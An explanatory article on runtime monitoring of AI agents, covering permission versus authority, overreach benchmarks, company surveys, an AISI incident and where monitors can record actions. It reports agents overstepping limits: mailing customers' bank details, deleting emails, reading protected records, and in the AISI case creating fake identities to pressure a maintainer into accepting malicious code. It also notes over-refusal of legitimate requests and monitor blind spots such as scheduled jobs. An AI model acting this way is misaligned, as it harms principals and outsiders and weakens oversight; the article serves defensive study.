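# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: detecting overreach and tracing high-risk actions to low-risk requests

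## How an AI agent turns a request into actions

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means observing what the agents do while they work, so that people can catch actions that go beyond the task. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, which it can use to open files, query a database, send mail or run commands on a computer. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the request is the instruction that starts its work. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misjudges its task may have changed a file or sent mail before anyone reads its answer.

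*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The distinction between agents and chatbots is not sharp, because both call outside tools. In one week of June, 60.3% of turns in Codex called at least one, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

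### From words to tool calls

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It relies on the harness, the software that passes it information and executes its tool calls.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together. The harness builds the model's input from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with either a final answer or text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as the mail tool with a recipient, a subject line and an attachment. The harness reads that text, runs the tool if the user's permissions allow it, appends the result to the input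 and sends the longer input back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A tool call is a single action on an outside system, together with its arguments and result. A run is the whole process from request to final answer, and its trace is the ordered record of its tool calls.

The model keeps no memory between runs, apart from notes that the harness may put back into its input. Each tool call is therefore shaped by the model's training and by that growing input, which contains the employee's request alongside every file and message the agent has read so far. The model also draws its words at random from the distribution it predicts, so the same request can lead to different tool calls on another run. Testing an agent beforehand gives a better idea of what it is likely to do, but can't predict exactly what it will do on a given run.

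Then there is the matter of where things run. The model usually sits in its provider's data centre, while the harness runs in a separate environment, often on the customer's own machines. Every effect on another system starts from a call that the harness executes, so the harness is the natural place to put an observer. (Usage of the word varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the company that develops the Claude models, reserves "harness" for the model's instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the surrounding environment separately.)

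*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness that strictly separates proposing a call from executing it. The model proposes a call, and the harness applies a policy to decide whether to allow it, deny it, or ask a person to confirm it. The run continues after a denial: the harness adds a message about the denial to the model's input, and the model may propose something else. For every call that goes ahead, the trace must include the permission decision, the start of the call, and its completion or failure, so that someone can later work out which call caused a problem.

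When the harness calls a database or a mail server, that system runs its own access check. The harness presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies an account. The database then allows or refuses access to customer records based on that account's permissions, regardless of the request that started the run.

### An invented example: the office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant, an AI agent with its own account. The account has permission to read the complaint queue, the customer database and the shared drive, and to send mail. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints for an outside agency that works for the company. The employee, acting for the company, is the assistant's principal in this task. Less than a minute later, the assistant reports that it has finished, and its log lists five calls.

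| Call | Time | What the harness executed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 | List this week's complaints | 14 complaints |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Read the records of the customers who complained | 14 customer records |
| 3 | 09:14:16 | Search the shared drive for a summary template | A list of files, a refund spreadsheet among them |
| 4 | 09:14:21 | Open the refund spreadsheet | Refunds, with customers' bank details |
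| 5 | 09:14:44 | Mail the summary and the spreadsheet to the agency | Confirmation that the mail has gone |

The task clearly needs the first call. Whether a summary needs the customers' records is debatable, and a careful clerk might look for a template. The fourth call has no apparent connection to the task, and the fifth sends bank details to another firm. All five passed the account's permission check because the account is allowed to read the drive and send mail. A permission covers what the account can technically do, which may be much more than the employee has entrusted to the assistant for this task.

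Something similar has happened in practice. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that had been asked only for a routine code review. When it could not find its configuration file, it read all the variables set on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

The log leaves three questions open, and runtime monitoring is an attempt to answer them.

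Most readers will think the assistant overstepped, but they can't establish that from the log alone. If the agency handled the company's refunds and the employee had meant to include the spreadsheet, the assistant would have done its job well, and the log would contain the same five lines.

Any of several inputs may have led the assistant to the spreadsheet: the employee's wording, the company's standing instructions, the list of files the search returned, or a sentence in one of the 14 customer complaints. The log gives the order of the calls, which is only weak evidence of what caused them.

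Someone would have had to notice the problem before the mail went out at 09:14:44, because the company can ask the agency to delete it but cannot recall it. The assistant had opened the spreadsheet 23 seconds earlier. That pace is not unusual. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds.

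Users of Anthropic's own products can set each kind of action to run always, wait for approval or stay blocked. Anthropic also describes an agent that files travel expenses and, when a hotel charge is rejected, pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. An office assistant that worked this way would have asked before call 4, and the employee could have stopped the mail. But people approve fewer actions one by one as they get used to an agent. Among newer users of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, but users can only step in if they are watching.

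The same study gives an idea of how common calls like the fifth one are. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible (for example, emailing a customer), and 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval of actions. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the office assistant's restricted permissions would place it among the safeguarded 80%. Anthropic also had to examine each call separately and could not join calls into runs, so the assistant would have entered the sample as scattered single calls, most of them ordinary reading.

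### Monitors, guards and their errors

A monitor is a system that observes an agent's actions and raises alerts, which notify a person or another program that an action deserves attention. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, suggests that organisations using agents monitor them live, raise alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, log actions and outcomes, and have some means of halting the agent. A monitor that only reads the log could alert the company at 09:14:45 that bank details had been sent outside the company. The alert would still be useful, because the company could phone the agency and warn its customers.

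To stop the email from being sent, the company would need a guard, which is a monitor that can block an action before the harness executes it. The experiments in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) include one. Before each tool call, a language model acting as judge receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed call and some notes on the tool and its effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It returns "allow" or "block", and a block ends the run, unlike a denial in Agentao. The guard also blocks the call if the judge crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable. At call 5, such a guard would have received the employee's request, the four earlier calls, the agency's address and the name of the attachment. That is enough information for a sound decision, but the guard could still make the wrong one.

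Monitors and guards can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about an acceptable action, and a missed case is an overreach (an action outside what the principal has entrusted to the agent) that raises no alert. Suppose the company's monitor raises an alert whenever an email with an attachment goes to an outside address. It would catch call 5 but also raise a false alarm over every invoice the assistant sends. The company could instead limit alerts to attachments with more than a thousand bank account numbers. This would stop the false alarms over invoices, but the monitor would miss a refund spreadsheet with 900 account numbers.

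### Why screening the request is not enough

A request can be screened before the agent starts, which is simpler than monitoring the agent as it works. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, separate models that read a request or a reply and return a safety judgement. The literature calls them guard models, although in this form they judge only text and do not inspect tool calls. Such a screen would have found nothing wrong with the request to the office assistant, because the employee asked only for a summary of complaints. A hundred colleagues could make the same request and get only a summary, so a screen strict enough to stop this employee would stop all of them. The spreadsheet first appeared at call 3, when the search returned its list of files, after the screen would have run.

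*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for requests of this kind. The search started from harmless tasks in OSWorld, a collection of tests for agents that operate a computer. A program reworded a task slightly, ran the agent, examined the outcome and reworded the task again. Each new wording had to remain realistic and harmless. In one case, the agent had to edit the settings of SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, to create an account with limited rights. The agent switched on password login for the entire machine, making it easier to attack. With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, the search produced harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of its starting points among operating-system tasks and 60.8% among tasks that span several applications.

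Those results show that harmless requests can end in harm with no attacker involved. A screen that reads only requests should pass all of these. The percentages do not measure how often ordinary office work goes wrong, because the program was searching for wordings that lead to trouble, and newer models may do better. Jones and colleagues also count a run as harmful when each step looks harmless but the steps together do damage, which could not be detected by reading the request. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a corresponding shift in safety testing, from judging whether an agent's reply complies with an unsafe request to examining the complete trace.

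The request is still useful to a monitor. *NEXUS* (2026) presents a monitor that examines the structure of an agent's planned tool calls, including their arguments, permissions and side effects. Its developers tested it on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, without giving it the text of the requests. It caught 70.5% of the harmful tasks, but only 50.8% of its alerts were correct, which means it also flagged about 120 of the harmless tasks, or 68%. It did poorly because AgentHarm often pairs a harmful task with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and the two differ mostly in what the user asked for. The office assistant's log is similarly hard to judge without the request, because opening the refund spreadsheet would be routine if the employee had asked about refunds.

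## Permission and authority

The office assistant's account could open the refund spreadsheet and mail it to the agency, but the assistant may still have overstepped. To decide whether it did, the company has to compare the assistant's calls with four limits.

Permissions set what its account can technically do. An administrator usually grants them in advance, for every task the agent may get.

Authority is what the principal has entrusted the agent to do in this task. It comes from the request, any standing instructions, and the ordinary understanding of what such a task involves.

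An agent's authority can be wider or narrower than what its task needs. Few employees would mind the assistant looking for a template, although it could write a summary without one. As an example of narrower authority, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing it would keep invoice processing going, and the payment system may permit both the vendor and the amount. But renewal means signing a contract, and the company asked the agent only to process invoices.

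The fourth limit is the user's own access rights, because employees cannot give an assistant authority they do not have. If the employee who wanted the summary has no right to see customers' bank details, even an explicit instruction to attach the refund spreadsheet would not authorise the assistant to open it.

An agent overreaches when it acts outside its authority, whether or not its permissions allow the action and whether or not harm follows. An agent can have permission to do something it has no authority to do, or authority to do something its permissions don't allow.

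| | Permissions allow it | Permissions do not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the agent's authority** | Listing this week's complaints | Reading a complaint in an archive that the account cannot open |
| **Outside the agent's authority** | Mailing the refund spreadsheet to the agency | Trying to open the payroll files |

Access checks handle the cases in the right-hand column, and a refused call usually leaves an error that a monitor can detect. The mailed spreadsheet is harder to detect because it produces no error. The archived complaint often makes things worse, because an administrator who is tired of hearing that the assistant is stuck may give it access to the whole archive. The account can then read much more than anyone intended.

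### The confused deputy

This problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write to the file, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

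Hardy explains that the compiler acted for both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but had no way to indicate which of them it was opening a file for. A rule against writing to the system directory would not have worked, since some people had good reasons to send output there. The engineers let the compiler choose which of its two roles to act in, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

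Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a specific file and grants the right to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file unless they had one.

The office assistant also acts for two parties. It takes requests from the employee and permissions from the company, so an employee could use it to reach files that the employee isn't allowed to open. But unlike the compiler, which wrote to the file that the customer named, an agent chooses files itself. The assistant can therefore send the wrong spreadsheet without anyone having named it. Capabilities that match the employee's own rights would not prevent this, since the employee may be allowed to open that spreadsheet.

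### Writing authority down

Anyone who wants to measure overreach needs a statement of the agent's authority to compare with its trace. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, present AuthorizationBench, a set of tests in which each task has a contract, A = (I, C, O):

- I is the instruction, meaning the principal's request in ordinary language.
- C is a list of completion criteria, which describe what a finished task looks like.
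- O is a list of out-of-authorisation actions, which the principal has not entrusted to the agent.

A trace completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in C, and it contains overreach if the agent performs at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent, so a trace can complete the task and still contain overreach. In one case, the principal asks the agent to diagnose an error in some code and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code on the forum through the principal's account and then reports the correct fix.

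The contracts are based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which the researchers collected from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They used language models to help vary the setting, stakes and circumstances, producing 286 tasks. Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, such as a vague request, a shortcut that is easier than the proper route, or a forged approval. The test environment does not block the forbidden action, but there is always a legitimate way to finish the task. A language model plays the principal, who answers questions but does not volunteer where the limits are.

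Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. A fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the 6,864 traces from these 24 configurations and found overreach in 19.2% of them. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

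| Comparison | Traces with overreach |
|---|---|
| Low effort / high effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Overreach would do direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious injection / benign pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. That conclusion goes too far, because their tasks all contain a temptation and much ordinary work does not. But the figure may be too low for the tests themselves, because the judge looked only for the actions listed in O, so an agent that overstepped in some other way still passed.

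The overall rate of overstepping barely differed between low and high effort because two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.9% of traces, down from 17.0% at low effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped in 19.6%, up from 16.2%. A company can't assume that a higher effort setting will make its agent more careful about limits.

A malicious injection is text that an outsider plants for the agent to read, such as a file with a false instruction or a forged policy. All four models overstepped more often under benign pressure than under malicious injections, perhaps partly because developers have worked hard on resistance to injections. A monitor that looks only for signs of an attack would therefore miss a good deal of overreach.

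The lower rate of overreach among agents that consulted the principal is encouraging, but it does not prove that asking prevents overreach. Some tasks may make agents both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and domain. Their simulated principal also answered every question, however many the agent asked. Some agents asked too late for the answer to help. In 214 of the 313 traces (68.4%) where the agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, it asked its first question only after overstepping.

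Good behaviour on one run is also limited evidence of good behaviour on the next. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. This is higher than the rate for single runs because some agents overstepped on some attempts but not others.

### Reading before checking

AuthorizationBench deals mainly with what the principal asked for. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) covers the user's own rights, and so a modern version of the confused deputy problem. Its tests are set in simulated companies, and each task comes in two versions with the same request, tools and policies. The versions differ only in one business record, which determines whether the user is entitled to what they want.

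For example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy lets the agent open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. The task has two versions, one where the recipient has passed and one where the recipient has failed. The agent succeeds only if it pays in the first version and neither pays nor opens the bank record in the second.

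An agent cannot tell the two versions apart until it looks up the verification. If it opens the bank record first and verification has failed, it commits a violation, even if it then refuses the payment. Zhao and Lin count a read as a violation only when the condition for it is false, so they do not count the same early read when verification happens to have succeeded.

Tests of 11 model configurations on 100 tasks found 1,115 violations in the versions where the user was not entitled to the result. In 78.3% of these, the agent read a protected source before checking the condition for reading it, usually at its first step. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures the agent made without enough evidence. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered the evidence it needed.

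The exact share depends on the choice of tasks. Reading was restricted in 42 of the 100, and Zhao and Lin had selected tasks partly by trying them out on models. They therefore wrote a separate set and fixed it before running any of the models on it. On the 12 tasks in that set that restricted reading, four models committed a total of 54 violations, all of them premature reads. Success rates on these tasks ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across the models. A checklist of about sixty words, which named the conditions to confirm but not the answers, raised every model's rate to at least 97.2%. The models could evidently apply the rules once told which ones mattered. But the checklist works only if someone has already identified the relevant rules for each task, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

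The order of events matters most for monitoring. A company that watches only payments and outgoing mail would have missed most of these violations. Requiring human approval before a message is sent has the same weakness. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, and points out that blocking a reply does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records.

### Hard cases

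Zhang and colleagues begin with an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails, all of them promotional or unimportant. This is overreach even though Emily lost nothing she wanted, because she asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. Counting such cases is also practical, because a monitor can compare a deletion with Emily's request as it happens, while she has to go through the deleted emails to learn that they were worthless. The harm can still affect how quickly someone needs to look into a case. Tasks in which overstepping would do no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all the overreach in AuthorizationBench, so a test that counted only harm would have missed that share.

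Vague requests are more difficult. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving an image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this. Permanently deleting the image is much harder to defend, although the wording of the request covers both actions. A vague request is best understood as authorizing what a sensible principal would expect. When an agent is unsure what that is, it can choose a reversible action or ask.

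Agents seem to rely heavily on having their limits spelled out. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same harmless programming tasks with and without a statement of what they were authorized to do. Claude Code overstepped in none of the tasks with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent checks its actions against the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. If so, any test that includes such a statement will make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users, who rarely write one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the harness also made a difference. Across the experiment's roughly 7,500 runs, agents overstepped substantially more often in permissive harnesses than in OpenHands, which asks the user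 before continuing.

An agent can also complete a task correctly by unauthorised means. In AuthorizationBench, agents completed the task in 6,327 traces and overstepped in 1,209 of them (19.1%), almost the same as the overall rate. A principal who sees only the correct answer has no reason to suspect overreach. Agents also overstepped in 106 traces where they didn't finish the task. In one of these, the agent had to find a target figure in its workspace, but it searched the user's home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file and eventually ran out of steps.

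*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task did not include a call, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. On this view, the office assistant's overreach began at call 4, when it opened the refund spreadsheet. That was data overreach, and mailing the spreadsheet afterward was action overreach.

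Opening the refund spreadsheet was the first overreach, unless the employee or the company had included refunds in the task. The search result identified the file as a refund spreadsheet, and a summary of complaints does not require anyone's bank details. The assistant was looking for a template and may need to open a file to find out what it contains, so if the file had been called "weekly summary", opening it would have been an honest mistake, and the first clear overreach would have been the mail. A strict reader might go back to the 14 customer records at call 2, if the complaints themselves contained everything the summary needed. Detecting overreach early helps the company because an alert at call 4 would have come while there was still time to stop the mail.

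### Asking too often

An agent could avoid nearly all overreach by asking before every step, but the employee would soon find it quicker to write the summary alone. DelegationBench tests for both overreach and unnecessary asking. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains a request, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared their majority view with the choices of ten models.

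The models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the scenarios where the students would have acted, and acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of those where the students would have held back. GPT-5.6 Sol leaned heavily towards acting, and did so in 54.8% of the scenarios where the students would have held back. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted least often in those scenarios (20.2%), but it also held back most often where the students would have acted (29.0%).

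These figures describe what models choose when shown a proposed action. Pochampally also gave them 48 of the scenarios as real tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its runs. The two settings differ in several ways, so the experiment does not explain the drop, but the drop is a good reason to watch what an agent does even if it gave careful answers in a questionnaire.

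Zhao and Lin found a similar split between the two leading models in their tests. GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon handled both versions of a task correctly almost equally often, at 59.8% and 59.3%. But in cases where the user was not entitled to the result, Gemini 4 Neon read protected records too early 34.3% of the time, while GPT 6.2 Astra committed a violation of any kind only 7.7% of the time. GPT 6.2 Astra also refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests, against 7.3% for Gemini 4 Neon. A monitor for overreach would raise few alerts about an agent that refuses too often, so a company that judges its agents by alerts alone will end up favouring overcautious ones.

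### Is ordinary language too vague to monitor?

A sceptic may object that all of this rests on a notion too vague for a machine to check. A database can determine whether an account may read a table, but a request such as "Summarise the week's complaints" doesn't specify exactly what an agent may do. A monitor that tried to enforce a limit would only add its own guess to the agent's.

The students in DelegationBench provide some support for this view. Pochampally measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right. The students also disagreed about actions that no one had requested. In one pair of scenarios, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user asked for the move in one scenario, but only asked the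 agent to review the calendar for conflicts in the other. Across 12 such pairs, the share of student votes for acting was 80.6% when the request covered the action and still 52.8% when it didn't. The models' share fell by at least 78.3 percentage points between the same conditions.

AuthorizationBench gives a more hopeful result. A human annotator reviewed 100 of the traces without seeing the automated judge's verdicts, and the two agreed about overreach in 97. This is limited evidence that the judge is reliable. It found overreach in about a fifth of all traces, so a judge that never found any would have matched it about 81% of the time across the full set. There was also only one annotator. Most importantly, the judge was given the contract's list of forbidden actions and had to recognise them in a trace, whereas a monitor in a company usually has to work out from the request what would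 count as overreach.

In one of the three disagreements, a principal asked an AI agent to send the performance dates from some show records to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought it had authority to send only the dates, while the automated judge classified the rest as harmless context. The difficulty lay in interpreting the request, since what the AI agent had sent was not in dispute.

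The objection therefore holds only near the boundary, where the best a monitor can do is refer the matter to the principal. Few people would debate whether a request for a summary covers sending customers' bank details to another firm. Companies can also make the boundary clearer by writing some of it down. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy, their decisions to act or ask were 97.3% to 100% correct, averaged over the two kinds of case. A short rule such as "never send bank details outside the company" would settle the office example, although no list of rules will anticipate every file an agent might find.

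A monitor that only raises alerts can also act on weaker evidence than a guard that blocks actions, because a false alert means a person spends a few minutes reading a trace, while a mistaken block stops legitimate work.

### Evidence from companies and a live test

Tests designed to tempt agents into overreach cannot measure how common it is in ordinary use. Companies have answered questions about this in several surveys, all paid for by firms that sell security products.

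The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. According to the association's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and only 8% answered that this never happened. *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), also from the association, adds that the 53% had chosen "occasionally or sometimes". Zenity's chief executive nevertheless called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, a much stronger claim than the answers support. The survey's wording also blurs permission and authority. The association gives the example of a procurement agent that is supposed to suggest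 vendors but emails a supplier for a quote. The agent's account evidently had permission to send the email, but the agent had no authority to request a quote.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29% had seen an agent act out of scope with a measurable impact on the organisation, and about 36% had caught a near miss. TechInformed notes that the respondents came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and that just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted, while the others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited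 access. Cequence Security emphasises that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the least access their work required.

The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey in January 2026, for Token Security, with 418 respondents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 65% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. EMA's figure is also 65%, but the two are not comparable because an incident need not involve overreach.

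The surveys make it likely that many companies have seen overreach, but they do not show how often it happens, because an organisation with one stray email in a million runs counts the same as one with a problem every day. Respondents can also report only what they noticed. In EMA's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, so an answer of "none that we know of" may be weak evidence that no overreach occurred.

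The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, details one serious case in its *Incident Report*. In an exercise in July 2026, agents had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

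In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents had permission to use the internet, and no one had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But setting an agent a puzzle on a simulated network does not authorize it to deceive strangers, so these actions were overreach even without an explicit prohibition. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. Some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed, so the error explains only part of the behaviour.

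The case is weak evidence of how often agents do this. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, under conditions that AISI had made unusually permissive. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute nonetheless considers the case the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

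AISI had no dedicated real-time monitor for the exercise. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team discovered it on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

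## What a monitor can see

AISI's security team discovered its agents' behaviour because data was leaving through Tor. A company can also record an agent's actions at points closer to the agent. Where it records them determines which actions it captures and in how much detail.

### Six places to take a record

Suppose the office assistant's harness runs on a company computer and reaches its tools through tool servers, which are programs that receive and carry out tool calls. The email the assistant sent at 09:14:44 could then appear in six records.

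| Place | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The employee's request, the earlier calls, and the proposed call with its arguments | What a tool or script does once it is running |
| Request gateway, a checkpoint between the harness and the tool servers | The tool's name, the recipient and the attachment | Calls that take another route, and usually the employee's request |
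| Tool server | The arguments it received and what it did with them | Calls to other tools, and the reason for this one |
| The mail system's own audit log | The sending account, the recipient and the time | The request behind the mail |
| Operating system kernel | Which program opened which file and connected to which address | The content of the mail, the tool's name and the request |
| Network | The addresses, the time and the amount of data | Encrypted content, and anything that stays on one computer |

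The harness has the most detailed record because it builds the model's input and receives every call the model proposes. But it records little of what a tool does once the tool starts running. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script it wrote earlier. If the script commits a change to a project's code, the harness records that the script was started but doesn't record the commit.

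The mail system's log includes every message that passes through the system, however the assistant sent it. But the log identifies senders by account, so if the assistant had used the employee's account instead of its own, its mail would look like the employee's.

A network monitor can usually see only addresses, times and volumes. These were enough for AISI because traffic to Tor is unusual in itself. They would be little help with call 5 if the company regularly mails the agency.

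### Recording in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs must go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so it is a good place to record nearly everything that happens on a computer. On Linux, many recorders use eBPF, a technology that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, without changes to the kernel or the observed software. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that such a recorder is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with, because it runs separately from the agent's process. This holds only while the kernel is sound, and *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a recorder of this kind, assumes that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges.

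Kernel monitoring captures little of the content an agent handles. Its record of call 4 might include the name of the refund spreadsheet and the program that opened it, but not the bank details inside or the employee's request. If the shared drive is on another machine, the assistant's computer may record only a connection to that machine. The record also includes activity from unrelated programs, which someone has to separate from the agent's.

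*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the missing content by combining two records. It copies the messages between the harness and the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and it records files, programs and connections from the kernel. It then matches the two records by checking which program started which, whether an event followed a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same file names, addresses or commands appear in both. A second language model reads the result.

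In one test, a coding agent had to build a project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. This is a single demonstration, so it does not show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The recording slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

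Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants. It therefore misses jobs the agent schedules for later, because the operating system's scheduler starts them, possibly hours after the agent has finished. Their own tool labels the files and connections an agent touches so that an investigator can link later events to the agent. It slowed their test tasks by at most 8%, but they have not measured how often the labels are wrong.

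Even a complete kernel record would not be enough to check many of the rules that people want agents to follow. Zheng, Wu and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. About 45% concerned events that a kernel control could check, such as running a command or running two commands in the right order. Another 38% depended on file contents, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Language models assigned the labels behind these percentages, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements.

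### guardscope

A control is software that checks an agent's actions as it runs, such as a guard or a gateway that applies a policy. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, present a way to measure which actions a control really checks. They started by listing 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, which fall roughly into six groups:

- **Inside the harness (2 paths):** a tool whose effect stays in the harness's memory, and a tool that works directly on files or connections.
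- **Other programs (2):** a program that finishes during the call, and one that keeps running afterwards.
- **Network connections (2):** a direct connection, and one through a helper program on the same computer.
- **Tool servers (4):** a call over HTTP (the protocol of the web), calls over two types of local channel, and a call that another tool makes.
- **Handing work over (2):** passing a task to another agent, or to a scheduler or similar service.
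- **Outside ordinary tool calls (3):** the harness acting on the model's text without a tool call, other kinds of request to a tool server, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

They then described eight designs for placing a control and worked out which paths each one should check.

| Design | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 |
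| The same gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1, and 1 prevented |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 |
| A policy engine inside the harness's process | 5 |
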